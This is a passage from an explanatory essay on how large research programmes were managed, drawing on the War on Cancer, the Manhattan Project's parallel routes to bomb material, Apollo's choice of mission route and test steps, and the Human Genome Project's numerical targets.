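Estimates of the value of cancer drugs differ in a similar way. Sun and colleagues cite Lichtenberg (2004), who found that drugs introduced between 1975 and 1995 gave the typical patient an extra year of life for about $3,000. The Wilson Quarterly (2009) summarises Cutler's view that the newest drugs cost $4,000 to $100,000 a year and typically extended life by only a few months. Both can be right, because Lichtenberg averaged over two decades of drugs, while Cutler described the latest ones, whose return is closer to the marginal return.

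### What brought the death rate down

The US cancer death rate has fallen for more than three decades. By 2023 it was 34 per cent below its 1991 peak, according to the American Cancer Society. *Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026), the society's annual report, estimates that the decline has averted 4.8 million deaths and projects about 626,000 cancer deaths in 2026. Five-year relative survival has risen from about half in the mid-1970s to 70 per cent for people diagnosed between 2015 and 2021, according to The ASCO Post's *ACS Report Shows 5-Year Survival for All Cancers Combined Has Reached 70%* (2026). Some of the largest recent gains are in cancers that used to kill most patients quickly. Survival rose from 32 to 62 per cent for myeloma, a blood cancer, and from 15 to 28 per cent for lung cancer, according to FOX 13.

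Rebecca Siegel, the report's lead author, said in a news release quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the gain in survival was largely the result of decades of research that had given doctors better tools. Goddard, Feuer and colleagues (2024) estimated how many deaths from five common cancers were averted by prevention, screening and treatment. They modelled how many Americans would have died of these cancers between 1975 and 2020 without any advances in the three areas, and compared that with the number who did. The table gives their results, as reported in NIH's *In five cancer types, prevention and screening have been major contributors* (2024).

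| Cancer | Deaths without any advances | Deaths averted | Share due to prevention or screening | Share due to treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 9.2 million | 3.45 million | 98% | 2% |
| Breast | 2.71 million | 1 million | 25% | 75% |
| Colorectal | 3.45 million | 940,000 | 79% | 21% |
| Prostate | 1.01 million | 360,000 | 56% | 44% |
| Cervical | 370,000 | 160,000 | 100% | 0% |
| All five | 16.7 million | 5.94 million | 80% | 20% |

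Treatment averted about 1.2 million deaths, nearly two-thirds of them from breast cancer. Tobacco control averted almost three times as many. Excluding lung cancer raises treatment's share of the averted deaths from 20 to about 45 per cent. That is still well below the 80 per cent that Sun and colleagues found, partly because they compared treatment only with earlier detection among people who already had cancer. Screening for cervical and colorectal cancer often removes growths before they become malignant, so the people it helps in this way never enter a study of cancer patients.

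The model probably understates how much treatment has contributed against cancer as a whole. The five cancers account for less than half of cancer deaths, and the researchers chose them partly because there are ways to prevent, detect or treat them. The five do not include childhood leukaemia or Hodgkin's disease, two of the clearest successes of chemotherapy.

The large share for tobacco control supports the idea that readiness matters. Epidemiologists had linked smoking to lung cancer by 1950, and the US Surgeon General confirmed the link in 1964, seven years before the National Cancer Act. The remaining work was to persuade people to quit and to change the rules on selling and advertising cigarettes. This could be done without knowing how smoke damages a cell, and it called for far less laboratory science than finding a cure.

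### From a chromosome to a drug

The history of imatinib, a pill for chronic myeloid leukaemia, shows how long the laboratory route could take. In 1960 Peter Nowell and David Hungerford in Philadelphia noticed an unusually small chromosome in the white blood cells of patients with this disease, but did not know what it did. In 1973 Janet Rowley in Chicago showed with new staining methods that two chromosomes had exchanged pieces.

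Researchers spent the 1980s working out why the exchange mattered. It joins a gene called ABL, which they already knew from a virus that causes leukaemia in mice, to part of another gene, BCR. The fused gene makes an enzyme that is permanently switched on and keeps the cell dividing. In 1990 several groups showed that the fused gene alone could cause a similar leukaemia in mice.

From then on, researchers knew what problems remained. Chemists had to find a molecule that blocked this enzyme without blocking the many similar enzymes that healthy cells need, and show that it was safe and effective. The Swiss company Ciba-Geigy had a promising compound by the early 1990s. In 1996 Brian Druker in Oregon and his collaborators at the company reported that it killed leukaemia cells in the laboratory and spared most normal ones. The first patients took the drug, imatinib, in 1998, and US regulators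 approved it in May 2001. In the main trial, 89 per cent of the patients who started on imatinib were alive five years later.

The whole process took 41 years, but approval came only 11 years after researchers confirmed the cause and less than three years after the first patient took the drug. A surge of funding in 1971 could not have produced the drug by 1976 because biologists did not yet have the methods for copying and reading genes, which they developed during the 1970s for many purposes besides cancer. More money in the 1990s might have saved a few years.

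Chronic myeloid leukaemia is also unusually simple, because one genetic fault drives it. Most common tumours carry many faults and can become resistant to a drug that blocks one of them. According to *Is it time for a new paradigm for systemic cancer treatment?* (2013), treatment for many common cancers still lagged behind progress in understanding their biology.

### A failure or a late return

The War on Cancer missed its own targets. Cancer remained unconquered in 1976. In the 1980s the NCI set a new goal of halving the death rate by 2000, but even now the rate has fallen only 34 per cent since 1991.

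The case for a late return rests on the treatments that arrived from the 1980s onwards, and breast cancer is the best example. But it is hard to say how much of that return came from the surge of 1971–75. The NCI's budget never fell back, so later discoveries also drew on later funding, as well as on work by drug companies and other countries. Lakdawalla and colleagues compare the total benefit of three decades of research and treatment with the total cost, so their estimates cannot show what the extra spending of the early 1970s added.

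A comparison with Europe does not settle the question either. *Progress in cancer epidemiology* estimates that the countries now in the European Union avoided about 5 million cancer deaths between 1989 and 2021, relative to the number expected if 1988 death rates had continued. About a third of these were stomach cancer deaths, and Bailar and Gornik attribute the decline in deaths from that disease largely or entirely to fewer people getting it. The United States avoided a similar number of cancer deaths in a smaller population, but smoking explains part of the difference, since lung cancer deaths rose among European women. European patients also benefited from American research, so the comparison does not show what would have happened without that research.

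Each further gain against cancer seems to have taken more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with results in several fields. For cancer, it measured effort by the number of scientific articles or clinical trials, and results by the years of life saved through lower death rates among patients. An early draft, described in Marginal Revolution's *A Very Depressing Paper on the Great Stagnation* (2016), linked each clinical trial to about eight lives saved per 100,000 people at first and about one later. The Incidental Economist's *Are scientific advances getting harder to achieve?* reports this as a nearly eightfold fall over 30 years.

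The measure has weaknesses. It depends on the survival of diagnosed patients, and it counts a small trial of a minor dose change the same as a large trial of a new drug. Bloom and colleagues also found signs that in some areas of medicine ideas become easier to find before they become harder. A field might follow that pattern if a basic discovery made a set of problems treatable and researchers solved the easiest ones first. In that case, the best time for a surge of funding into cancer treatment would have been the 1980s or 1990s, once biologists knew which genes to look at.

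Planners in 1971 could not have known that date. They could have spent more on reducing smoking, which was already known to cause cancer, and spread the rest across basic biology instead of putting so much into the search for a human leukaemia virus. Some of that money would still have gone to virologists, and a study of a chicken virus led to the discovery of the cell's own cancer genes.

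## Trying several approaches at once: the Manhattan Project

A funder who cannot tell which approach will work can pay for parallel approaches, meaning several different solutions to one problem pursued at the same time, when any one of them would suffice. The planners of the cancer virus programme bet on one approach instead. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (Abernathy and Rosenbloom, 1969) describes three benefits of parallel approaches: better information for the eventual choice, options that stay open, and insurance against a bad result. The standard example is the Manhattan Project, whose managers built several kinds of factory and worked on several bomb designs because they did not know which would succeed.

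### What physicists knew in 1940

The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission in December 1938. When a neutron hits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split in two, releasing energy and more neutrons. If those neutrons split further nuclei, a chain reaction follows. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes the physicist Henry Smyth, who wrote the project's official account, on what was known about fission in 1940. Physicists had published the main facts, and a chain reaction was clearly possible in principle. But equally able physicists made conflicting predictions, often from samples too small to see under a microscope, and Smyth called the subject "an art, rather than a science".

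According to Smyth's report, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the urgent questions that summer were whether a chain reaction would run under any circumstances, whether anyone could separate uranium-235 on a large scale, and whether the project could get its other materials in sufficient purity and quantity. Uranium-235 is the isotope, or variety of atom, that splits most readily, but it makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. It is chemically identical to the rest, so engineers have to separate it by exploiting a weight difference of about 1 per cent.

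Physicists could list these problems but could not say how large they were. In November 1941 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences (1941) estimated that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235. It expected bombs within three or four years if the country made every effort, at a cost of $50 million to $100 million for the separation plant and about $30 million for everything else. The committee was right about the time, but the actual cost was more than ten times its estimate.

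The uncertainty had barely narrowed by October 1942. That month Leslie Groves, the army general who had just taken over the project, asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they knew the amount of material a bomb required. He expected an error of 25 or 50 per cent. They said they might be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, which made it impossible to plan the size of a factory.

### Many routes and no pilot plants

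By 1941, scientists had identified seven methods of separating uranium isotopes. The National Academy committee considered two of them definitely adequate: spinning uranium gas in a centrifuge, and gaseous diffusion, which pushes the gas through porous barriers that lighter molecules cross slightly faster. Another method, electromagnetic separation, sends charged atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more sharply.

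Plutonium offered a way to avoid separating uranium isotopes. Uranium-238, the common isotope, turns into plutonium inside a nuclear reactor, and plutonium also splits readily. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can extract it from uranium without sorting atoms by weight. But a team in California had isolated it only in early 1941, and nobody had built a reactor. Chemists in Chicago studied twelve possible ways to extract plutonium.

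In May 1942 officials were supporting five ways of making bomb material, each expected to cost about $100 million, according to *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011). James Conant, one of the scientists in charge, wrote to Vannevar Bush, who headed the wartime research office, that all five looked equally promising but that one might reach production six months or a year before another. Dropping some of them then might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". He was right to distrust rankings of the methods, which Scherer says changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Officials cancelled the centrifuge plant in November 1942, a year after a National Academy committee had named the centrifuge one of the two safest choices.

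By that month they had also decided to skip pilot plants and go straight from laboratory research to full-scale production. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago would not produce the first self-sustaining chain reaction until a month later. The chemical company DuPont did build a small test plant for plutonium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, but it designed and built the full-scale works at Hanford, Washington, without waiting for the results.

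Skipping a stage saves time but costs money. Suppose, in a hypothetical project, that a pilot plant takes a year. Skipping it raises the chance that engineers have to rebuild part of the main plant from 10 to 40 per cent, and a rebuild takes another year and costs $200 million. On average, skipping the pilot plant saves about 8.4 months and costs an extra $60 million, minus whatever the pilot would have cost. This is worthwhile if each month of delay does more than about $7 million of harm. Groves had no doubt that it did, and Lenfle quotes his view that "time was more important than money".

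### The crisis of 1944

The Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, which opened in 1943 under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, had to turn the material into a bomb. Its first choice was the gun design, which fires one piece of uranium or plutonium into another so that together they are large enough to explode. Most of the work went into a plutonium gun, since a gun that worked with plutonium would need only minor changes to work with uranium. A small group studied a backup design, implosion, in which explosives surrounding a plutonium core crush it. An even smaller group studied a fusion bomb, which Oppenheimer did not expect to be ready during the war.

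In April 1944 Los Alamos received its first plutonium from a reactor. The atoms in it split spontaneously at five times the rate of those in earlier samples, which had come from a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, attributes the higher rate to plutonium-240, which forms when some plutonium atoms in a reactor absorb an extra neutron and is practically impossible to remove. Its stray neutrons would start the chain reaction before the two pieces in the gun had fully met, and the bomb would fizzle. By July the scientists had concluded that a plutonium gun would never work.

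The uranium plants were also in trouble. They had missed all their original delivery dates, and none had enriched uranium far enough for a bomb. Engineers were finding problems at full scale that they might have found earlier with pilot plants. The project had no workable design for a plutonium bomb, and it lacked the enriched uranium for its gun-type bomb.

Oppenheimer reorganised Los Alamos around implosion in two weeks. Some scientists doubted that implosion was possible, because the core had to collapse with perfect symmetry, but the backup group had already made important findings. When Oppenheimer stopped work on the plutonium gun, he kept its people and equipment together so that work could restart within the next month with little loss of time if the new measurements were wrong. The laboratory settled the implosion design around the end of February 1945 and tested it successfully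 on 16 July.

The uranium route recovered with help from a method the project had discarded. Thermal diffusion, which separates isotopes using a temperature difference, could not enrich uranium enough for a bomb, but the physicist Philip Abelson had kept working on it for the US Navy. In June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested to Groves that thermal diffusion could supply slightly enriched uranium to the other plants. If the uranium entering a plant contains a fifth more uranium-235, the same machines can produce roughly a fifth more product. Groves gave an engineering firm 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant. By April 1945 the managers had confirmed that the best order was thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then electromagnetic separation.

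Lenfle thinks this combination very probably saved the uranium bomb. He uses it to correct the usual picture of parallel approaches as a race in which managers keep the winner and drop the losers. The managers thought of the methods as competitors between 1942 and 1944, but they escaped the crisis by combining them, bringing back a method they had rejected and moving staff from one design to another.

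Parallel approaches cannot always be combined. The three separation methods could be, because they all produced uranium enriched to different degrees, so each plant could use another's output without a redesign. The uranium and plutonium routes could not be combined in this way, and the managers had to complete both. The United States dropped a uranium gun-type bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and a plutonium implosion bomb on Nagasaki three days later.

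### What the routes cost

The project's cost rose from a first estimate of $148 million to $2.2 billion. In December 1942 Bush was still telling President Roosevelt to expect $400 million, according to Wellerstein's *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013). Most of the money went on factories, according to Ord's breakdown of the spending.

| Part of the project | Share of cost |
|---|---|
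| Gaseous diffusion plant, Oak Ridge | 26% |
| Electromagnetic plant, Oak Ridge | 24% |
| Thermal diffusion plant, Oak Ridge | 1% |
| Other spending at Oak Ridge, including the test plutonium plant | 9% |
| Plutonium works, Hanford | 20% |
| Los Alamos laboratory | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Materials, heavy water, aircraft and overheads | 12% |

The three separation plants together cost about $1 billion, nearly seven times the first estimate for the whole project. Pursuing several approaches at once explains only part of the overrun, because even a single route would have cost far more than expected.

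In hindsight, much of this money achieved little. Ord calculates that the uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs. A planner who knew in 1942 that implosion would work could have built only Hanford and Los Alamos. But in the summer of 1944, uranium had a workable bomb design and plutonium did not. If implosion had failed, the uranium plants would have been the project's only way to a bomb, so the money spent on them is better understood as insurance.

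The project made a worse mistake with the centrifuge. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States made it work with fairly minor changes, and it proved about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. It is now the main way to enrich uranium, according to the Nuclear Museum. In Ord's view, the wartime teams settled too quickly on one basic design and then only adjusted the details. The project had tried seven ways to separate uranium but only a narrow range of centrifuge designs.

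The project could expand so fast because, as the table also shows, about two-thirds of the money went on construction and only 8 per cent on scientific work. At its peak in June 1944, the project employed around 125,000 people, most of whom were not scientists. It could buy steel, electricity and building labour within months, but it could not have hired many more leading physicists. Parallel approaches are harder to pursue when they all need the same few experts, since each new team takes people from the others.

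### How many approaches to try

In the 1950s, economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, asked when this kind of duplication is efficient. The best-known answer, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), used the atomic bomb as an illustration. It argued that parallel approaches make most sense when the technical advance is large, when nobody has good grounds for choosing between the options, and when early trials are cheap compared with the finished system. The result must also be needed urgently, because if there is plenty of time, it is better to do more background research before developing anything.

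If each approach has a chance p of working, and the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of n approaches works is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.4, the first approach adds 0.40 to that chance, the second 0.24, the third 0.14 and the fourth 0.09. Each approach adds less than the one before because it helps only if all the earlier ones fail.

Scherer describes how Nelson applied this to a fighter aircraft. Building and testing a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40 per cent chance that the design is good, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it takes another $100 million and 50 months. An air force that tests several prototypes at once can choose a good one to finish, if there is one. The last column of the table adds $1 million for each month until completion.

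| Prototypes tested at once | Chance of at least one good design | Expected cost, millions | Expected time, months | Cost including delay, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | $90.0 | 58.0 | $148.0 |
| 2 | 0.64 | $88.0 | 50.8 | $138.8 |
| 3 | 0.78 | $90.8 | 46.5 | $137.3 |
| 4 | 0.87 | $96.5 | 43.9 | $140.4 |
| 5 | 0.92 | $103.9 | 42.3 | $146.2 |

Developing two prototypes is faster and cheaper than developing one, because the air force can often drop a bad design instead of having to finish it. If each month of delay costs $1 million, the best number is three, and it rises only to six at $10 million a month. These figures agree with RAND's general conclusion, as Lenfle reports it, that the value of extra trials falls quickly beyond three or four.

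That rule depends on each approach having a reasonable chance of success. Scherer also modelled a search in which each trial had only a 1 per cent chance of success, as in the early stages of drug discovery. In one version, the most profitable plan was to run 108 trials at once, and even then the chance of at least one success was 66 per cent.

His main criticism of Nelson's example is that it leaves out the option of testing prototypes one at a time and stopping at the first good one. With up to three tests, this costs $80.4 million on average, less than any plan in the table, but takes 65.7 months. It is the better choice if delay costs less than about $500,000 a month. Combining parallel and sequential testing may be better still. In the drug-like search, splitting the trials into two rounds raised profits considerably, because a success in the first round made the second unnecessary.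 Third and fourth rounds added little.

### When the approaches fail together

The formula assumes that the approaches succeed or fail independently, but they often share a weakness. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that some common obstacle defeats every approach, and that without such an obstacle each approach independently has an 80 per cent chance of working. A single approach still has a 40 per cent chance of success. But adding a second raises the chance only to 48 per cent, instead of 64 per cent, and a third raises it to just under 50 per cent. No number of further approaches can raise it above 50 per cent.

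All the routes to the atomic bomb depended on the physics of the chain reaction. If a bomb had needed ten times as much material as the scientists expected, every plant would have been too small. Fission was well enough understood by 1942 to make a complete failure unlikely, and the plutonium and uranium routes differed enough for one to survive a problem with the other. The contractors in the cancer virus programme had no such protection, because they were all looking for a human leukaemia virus. When the gun design failed for plutonium, even twelve ways of extracting the metal would not have helped, because the fault lay at a later step. The project survived because it also had a second bomb design.

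Sommer and Loch (2004), in *Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty*, raise a different objection. They simulated projects in which managers do not know which factors matter. When a team could not test its ideas under realistic conditions, adjusting one plan by trial and error worked better than running several plans and picking the best. As projects became more complex, the best number of parallel trials could fall, because managers learned less from each trial about how the finished product would perform. The Manhattan Project, however, could run realistic tests. Los Alamos measured reactor-made plutonium a year before it needed a bomb, and exploded an implosion device before one was used in war.

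### How far the example carries

The Manhattan Project is the standard case for parallel approaches, but it did not meet Nelson's condition that early trials be cheap. Its managers built full-scale factories for rival methods before they knew whether any would work. Only the prospect of great harm from delay could justify that, and they expected such harm because they feared Germany would get the bomb first. Wellerstein points out that Germany never committed the people or money that a real bomb programme required. The managers' decision was reasonable given what they knew in 1942, but the months they saved mattered less against Germany than they supposed.

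It is also hard to say how many months the parallel approaches saved. Lenfle believes that an orderly programme, with basic research first, would have taken years longer. Germany's wartime programme offers a rough comparison. German scientists measured graphite incorrectly and rejected it for reactors, which left them dependent on heavy water. The Allies then repeatedly sabotaged the Norwegian plant that supplied it. This shows the danger of relying on one route, but Germany also spent far less than the United States, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of trying several routes from the effect of having more money.

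Secrecy protected the project from congressional scrutiny. Bush advised Roosevelt against defending the budget before a congressional committee, and the early money came from the President's discretionary funds. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service calls a "blank check", though they knew almost nothing about the work. The project overspent its budget fivefold, cancelled one plant and built three rival ones. An open programme would have had to defend this duplication every year, and legislators might well have insisted on a single method in 1942.

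The authority of Groves and Oppenheimer is just as hard to reproduce. They were among the few people who could see the whole project, and they could move staff between approaches as soon as the evidence changed. In most fields, independent laboratories already pursue different approaches without anyone planning it. But nobody can order them to switch to the most promising one within two weeks, and Myers's estimates for medical research suggest that using grants to persuade them would be expensive.

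## Clear measures of success: Apollo and the Human Genome Project

Oppenheimer could abandon the plutonium gun in July 1944 because his staff had measured how often atoms of reactor-made plutonium split on their own, and the physicists at Los Alamos agreed on what the result meant. Few research programmes have such a decisive test. A success measure is an agreed, observable test of whether a programme is making progress or has reached its goal. With one, managers can divide the work among teams that never meet, because each team knows what its part must do. They can also drop an approach that keeps failing, and settle disputes between departments without deciding whose judgement to trust. When legislators ask what last year's money bought, officials can give an answer that outsiders can check.

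A Moon landing is a yes-or-no goal. It is easy to verify, but it gives no measure of how close success is. A running count, such as the number of DNA letters read, shows progress from year to year, but people can raise it in ways that do little for its purpose. Cancer screening, for example, raised survival rates partly by finding growths that would never have harmed anyone. NASA started with a yes-or-no goal and broke it into smaller ones, while the leaders of the Human Genome Project relied mainly on counts.

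### Breaking the Moon landing into tests

On 25 May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to "landing a man on the moon and returning him safely to earth" before the end of the decade. According to Hansen (1995) in *Enchanted Rendezvous*, a history written for NASA, the agency had by then launched only one astronaut, on a fifteen-minute flight that did not reach orbit. Robert Gilruth, who led the group responsible for crewed spacecraft, heard the speech on an aeroplane's radio and was aghast. NASA was not sure how to land on the Moon, let alone in under nine years.

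The Congressional Research Service lists five official goals for Apollo: landing people on the Moon, developing technology for other national interests in space, making the United States pre-eminent in space, exploring the Moon scientifically and learning to work on its surface. Only the landing had a deadline and an obvious test, so it took priority when the goals conflicted. Science suffered most, and only one of the twelve astronauts who walked on the Moon was a professional scientist, the geologist Harrison Schmitt, who flew on the last mission.

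Engineers worked backwards from the landing to identify what they had to demonstrate first. A crew had to survive in space for more than a week, join two spacecraft in orbit and work outside in a spacesuit. NASA tested these abilities in Earth orbit during the ten crewed Gemini flights of 1965 and 1966. Some scientists feared that a lander would sink into deep dust, but in June 1966 the uncrewed probe Surveyor 1 landed gently on the Moon and the surface held its weight. Each of these questions had a yes-or-no answer, and different teams could work on them at the same time.

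### Choosing a route

The largest early dispute in Apollo was over how to reach the Moon. The Planetary Society's *John Houbolt and the Lunar Orbit Rendezvous* describes three options. In direct ascent, a huge rocket would send one large spacecraft to the lunar surface and back. In Earth-orbit rendezvous, smaller rockets would carry up the parts of a large spacecraft for assembly near Earth, and astronauts would then land it on the Moon. In lunar-orbit rendezvous, the main ship would stay in orbit around the Moon while a small lander went down, came back up and docked with it.

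The third option saves a lot of weight. Getting from lunar orbit to the surface and back takes a change in speed of about 2 kilometres per second each way, and NASA's engines expelled their exhaust at about 3 kilometres per second. By the rocket equation, the starting mass is e^(4/3), or about 3.8, times the final mass. Every tonne that lands and returns therefore needs nearly three tonnes of fuel, even before counting the tanks and engines. The heat shield and the fuel for the trip home aren't needed on the surface, and William Michael, an engineer at NASA's Langley research centre in Virginia, calculated in early 1960 that leaving them in orbit could halve the weight of the whole mission.

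Most of his colleagues thought the idea reckless. Nobody had ever joined two spacecraft, and if the docking failed near the Moon, no one could rescue the crew. When a committee ranked the options in June 1961, none of its six voting members put lunar-orbit rendezvous first. It finished only slightly ahead of a scheme in which astronauts would land beside a store of parts and fuel and assemble their own return vehicle. A second committee had been instructed to consider only rendezvous in Earth orbit, so it refused to discuss the idea. Both committees were working towards Kennedy's clear goal, but that did not by itself lead them to the best route.

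John Houbolt, the Langley engineer who campaigned hardest for lunar-orbit rendezvous, bypassed them in November 1961 by writing to Robert Seamans, NASA's second most senior official. In the nine-page letter he asked, "Do we want to go to the moon or not?" Seamans passed it to the managers in charge of crewed flight, who ordered a proper comparison. By then the alternatives were looking worse. The rocket for direct ascent would take too long to develop. Earth-orbit rendezvous meant landing a spacecraft so large that the crew could not see the ground properly, and engineers considered giving it an external porch or a glass bubble. Lunar-orbit rendezvous would let them design a separate vehicle just for landing.

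Once Gilruth's group had accepted lunar-orbit rendezvous, the main resistance came from Wernher von Braun's rocket centre in Alabama. Its engineers preferred Earth-orbit rendezvous because it needed advanced versions of their rockets and an orbiting platform that might serve as a space station. Von Braun surprised them on 7 June 1962 by endorsing the lunar-orbit plan. Hansen thinks the deadline was the main reason, since work on the spacecraft could not advance until NASA chose a route. Hill (2004), in *Decision point*, argues that money mattered as much as engineering. Supporters of the plan then persuaded NASA's administrator, James Webb, who had still favoured direct ascent. NASA announced the choice on 11 July 1962, over the objections of Kennedy's science adviser.

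George Low, a senior NASA manager at the time, wrote twenty years later that Apollo would probably have failed with any other route. This remains an informed opinion, since nobody tried the others. Gilruth believed that his group would have made the same choice without Houbolt's letter. The deadline helped end the argument in under fourteen months. It gave NASA a reason to reject direct ascent and to set aside the space station, which was a sensible aim under Apollo's other goals. NASA could use the deadline this way only after engineers had calculated how long each option would take and how much it would weigh.

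### Testing the whole rocket at once

Rocket engineers had traditionally tested one stage at a time. They flew a live first stage with dead weight on top, and added a live second stage only after the first had worked. George Mueller, who took charge of crewed spaceflight in September 1963, abandoned this method for the Saturn V, the three-stage rocket built to send astronauts to the Moon. *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule* (Mueller, 1963), a two-page memo, told NASA's centres that the rocket's first flight should use all live stages and carry a complete spacecraft. According to a first-hand account from von Braun's team in *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, the idea seemed unrealistic to engineers who had learned to change one thing at a time.

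Suppose each of the three stages has a 10 per cent chance of failing on its first flight. A flight of the whole rocket then succeeds 73 per cent of the time (0.9³ ≈ 0.73), and one success replaces at least three separate flights. But a failure early in the flight destroys the upper stages before engineers learn anything about them. For the Saturn V, testing in steps would have taken four separate flights and about 12 more months.

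Mueller also set a test for when astronauts could fly. His official schedule reserved the first six Saturn Vs for uncrewed flights, but he told planners to be ready to put a crew on the third if the first two succeeded. The first flew on 9 November 1967, ten months late, and worked. The second, in April 1968, shook violently, lost two engines early and failed to restart its third stage, so it was hard to call a success. Engineers traced the faults and tested their repairs on the ground, and in December 1968 NASA used the third Saturn V to send the three astronauts of Apollo 8 around the Moon. The lander was behind schedule, and according to American intelligence reports, the Soviet Union might send a crew around the Moon first. The mission went well, but NASA had relaxed its own test under pressure from the schedule.

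Managers had paid too little attention to safety once before. On 27 January 1967 a fire killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a rehearsal on the launch pad. Their cabin contained pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure, which made nylon and other ordinary materials burn fiercely. The hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure held it shut. NASA had not classed the rehearsal as hazardous because the rocket contained no fuel. More than a year earlier, the programme's director had sharply criticised the spacecraft contractor's workmanship and delays. Everyone could see when a delivery was late, but nobody had an equally visible measure of the danger to the crew.

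NASA stopped crewed flights for 21 months but continued uncrewed tests. Engineers designed a hatch that opened outwards within seconds, replaced most of the flammable materials and added nitrogen to the cabin air on the launch pad. In 1967 planners divided the remaining work towards a Moon landing into lettered steps, each of which had to succeed before the next could begin.

| Step | What it tested | Flight |
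|---|---|---|
| A | Saturn V and main spacecraft, no crew | Apollo 4, November 1967; Apollo 6, April 1968 |
| B | Lander, no crew | Apollo 5, January 1968 |
| C | Main spacecraft with a crew, in Earth orbit | Apollo 7, October 1968 |
| Added later | Main spacecraft with a crew, in lunar orbit | Apollo 8, December 1968 |
| D | Both vehicles with a crew, in Earth orbit | Apollo 9, March 1969 |
| E | Both vehicles, far from Earth | Skipped after Apollo 8 |
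| F | Full rehearsal in lunar orbit without landing | Apollo 10, May 1969 |
| G | Landing | Apollo 11, July 1969 |

The list let managers change the plan without losing track of what they still had to prove. When the lander was late, they moved up the flight around the Moon, then dropped a step that no longer tested anything new. Apollo 11 flew on the sixth Saturn V, which Mueller's schedule had reserved for an uncrewed test.

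### The comparison with the bomb and energy research

The Congressional Research Service compares Apollo with the Manhattan Project and federal energy research on four criteria: clarity of goal, funding, the threat that prompted the programme and the customer for the result. Apollo and the Manhattan Project each had one specific goal, a foreign rival and a government that would use the technology itself. Energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and it could succeed only if private buyers wanted the results.

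This account reasonably explains why Apollo is a poor model for energy policy, but it is weak evidence that clear goals produce success. The bomb and Moon programmes resemble each other on every comparison, and energy research differs from both. Peak spending on energy research was also a much smaller share of the economy. With only three programmes, nobody can tell whether the goal, the rival, the customer or the money made the difference.

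### Counting DNA letters

The leaders of the Human Genome Project published numerical targets and then reported whether they had met them. The human genome is a sequence of about three billion pairs of chemical units called bases, written as the letters A, C, G and T. The NIH and the US Department of Energy started the American part of the project in 1990 and planned to finish in 2005. They assumed a budget of $200 million a year in 1991 dollars, or about $3 billion over 15 years.

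The Human Genome Project's first five-year plan put maps and better technology ahead of sequencing the human genome. A genetic map gives the order of markers along each chromosome, based on how often parents pass them on together. A physical map gives the positions of short, recognisable stretches of DNA. With these landmarks, each laboratory could sequence a different region and be confident that the pieces would fit together.

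By 1993 some of this work was ahead of schedule, so Collins and Galas set new targets for 1998 in *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project*. They wanted a landmark every 100,000 bases, or about 30,000 in all. The project's leaders published a third plan in October 1998. The table compares the targets with the results.

| Measure | Target for 1998 | Position in October 1998 | Target for 2003 | Result |
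|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks on the physical map | 30,000 | 52,000 | Already met | – |
| Finished sequence | 80 million bases, all species | 180 million human, 111 million other | Whole human genome | 99% of the gene-containing part |
| Capacity per year | 50 million bases | 90 million | 500 million | Over 1,400 million |
| Cost per finished base | $0.50 | About $0.50 | $0.25 or less | Under $0.09 |

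In October 1998, eight years into the project, laboratories had finished only about 6 per cent of the human genome. At that average pace, the rest would have taken another 125 years, so the project would have looked like a failure if judged by finished sequence alone. Capacity and cost were better measures because they showed how fast laboratories would soon be able to work. Sequencing the whole genome would take six years at 500 million bases a year and just over two at 1,400 million.

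The targets also exposed problems. The first plan had called for 600 trainees a year, which Collins and Galas reported was unattainable because universities couldn't train that many people across several disciplines. Funding had stayed close to the planners' estimates in 1991 and 1992, but in 1993 the project received $170.6 million, when they had projected a need for $218.9 million. Collins and Galas could therefore ask for a specific sum, arguing that sequencing technology alone needed $100 million a year if the project was to finish by 2005.

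A cost target can encourage careless work, so the leaders also required that a finished sequence contain no more than one error in 10,000 bases. Two copies of the human genome differ at roughly one base in 1,000, and researchers wanted the sequence mainly to find such differences. At the required accuracy, someone comparing a perfect sequence with the reference would find about ten real differences for every error, but at 99 per cent accuracy they would find about ten errors for every real difference.

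In Bermuda in 1996, the laboratories also agreed to post each assembled stretch of 1,000 to 2,000 bases on a public website within 24 hours. The previous American policy had allowed six months. These "Bermuda rules" were meant to speed research and discourage patents on genes. They also let anyone check a laboratory's claims about how much it had sequenced. A laboratory that broke the rules could expect this to count against it when it next applied for a grant.

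### The race with Celera

In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and a maker of sequencing machines formed a company, Celera, to sequence the genome within three years. The public laboratories cut the genome into large pieces whose positions they knew, then broke up and sequenced each piece. Venter proposed to break up the whole genome at once and have computers reassemble it. This avoided having to map large pieces first, but the genome contains many repeated stretches, which a computer can easily put in the wrong place.

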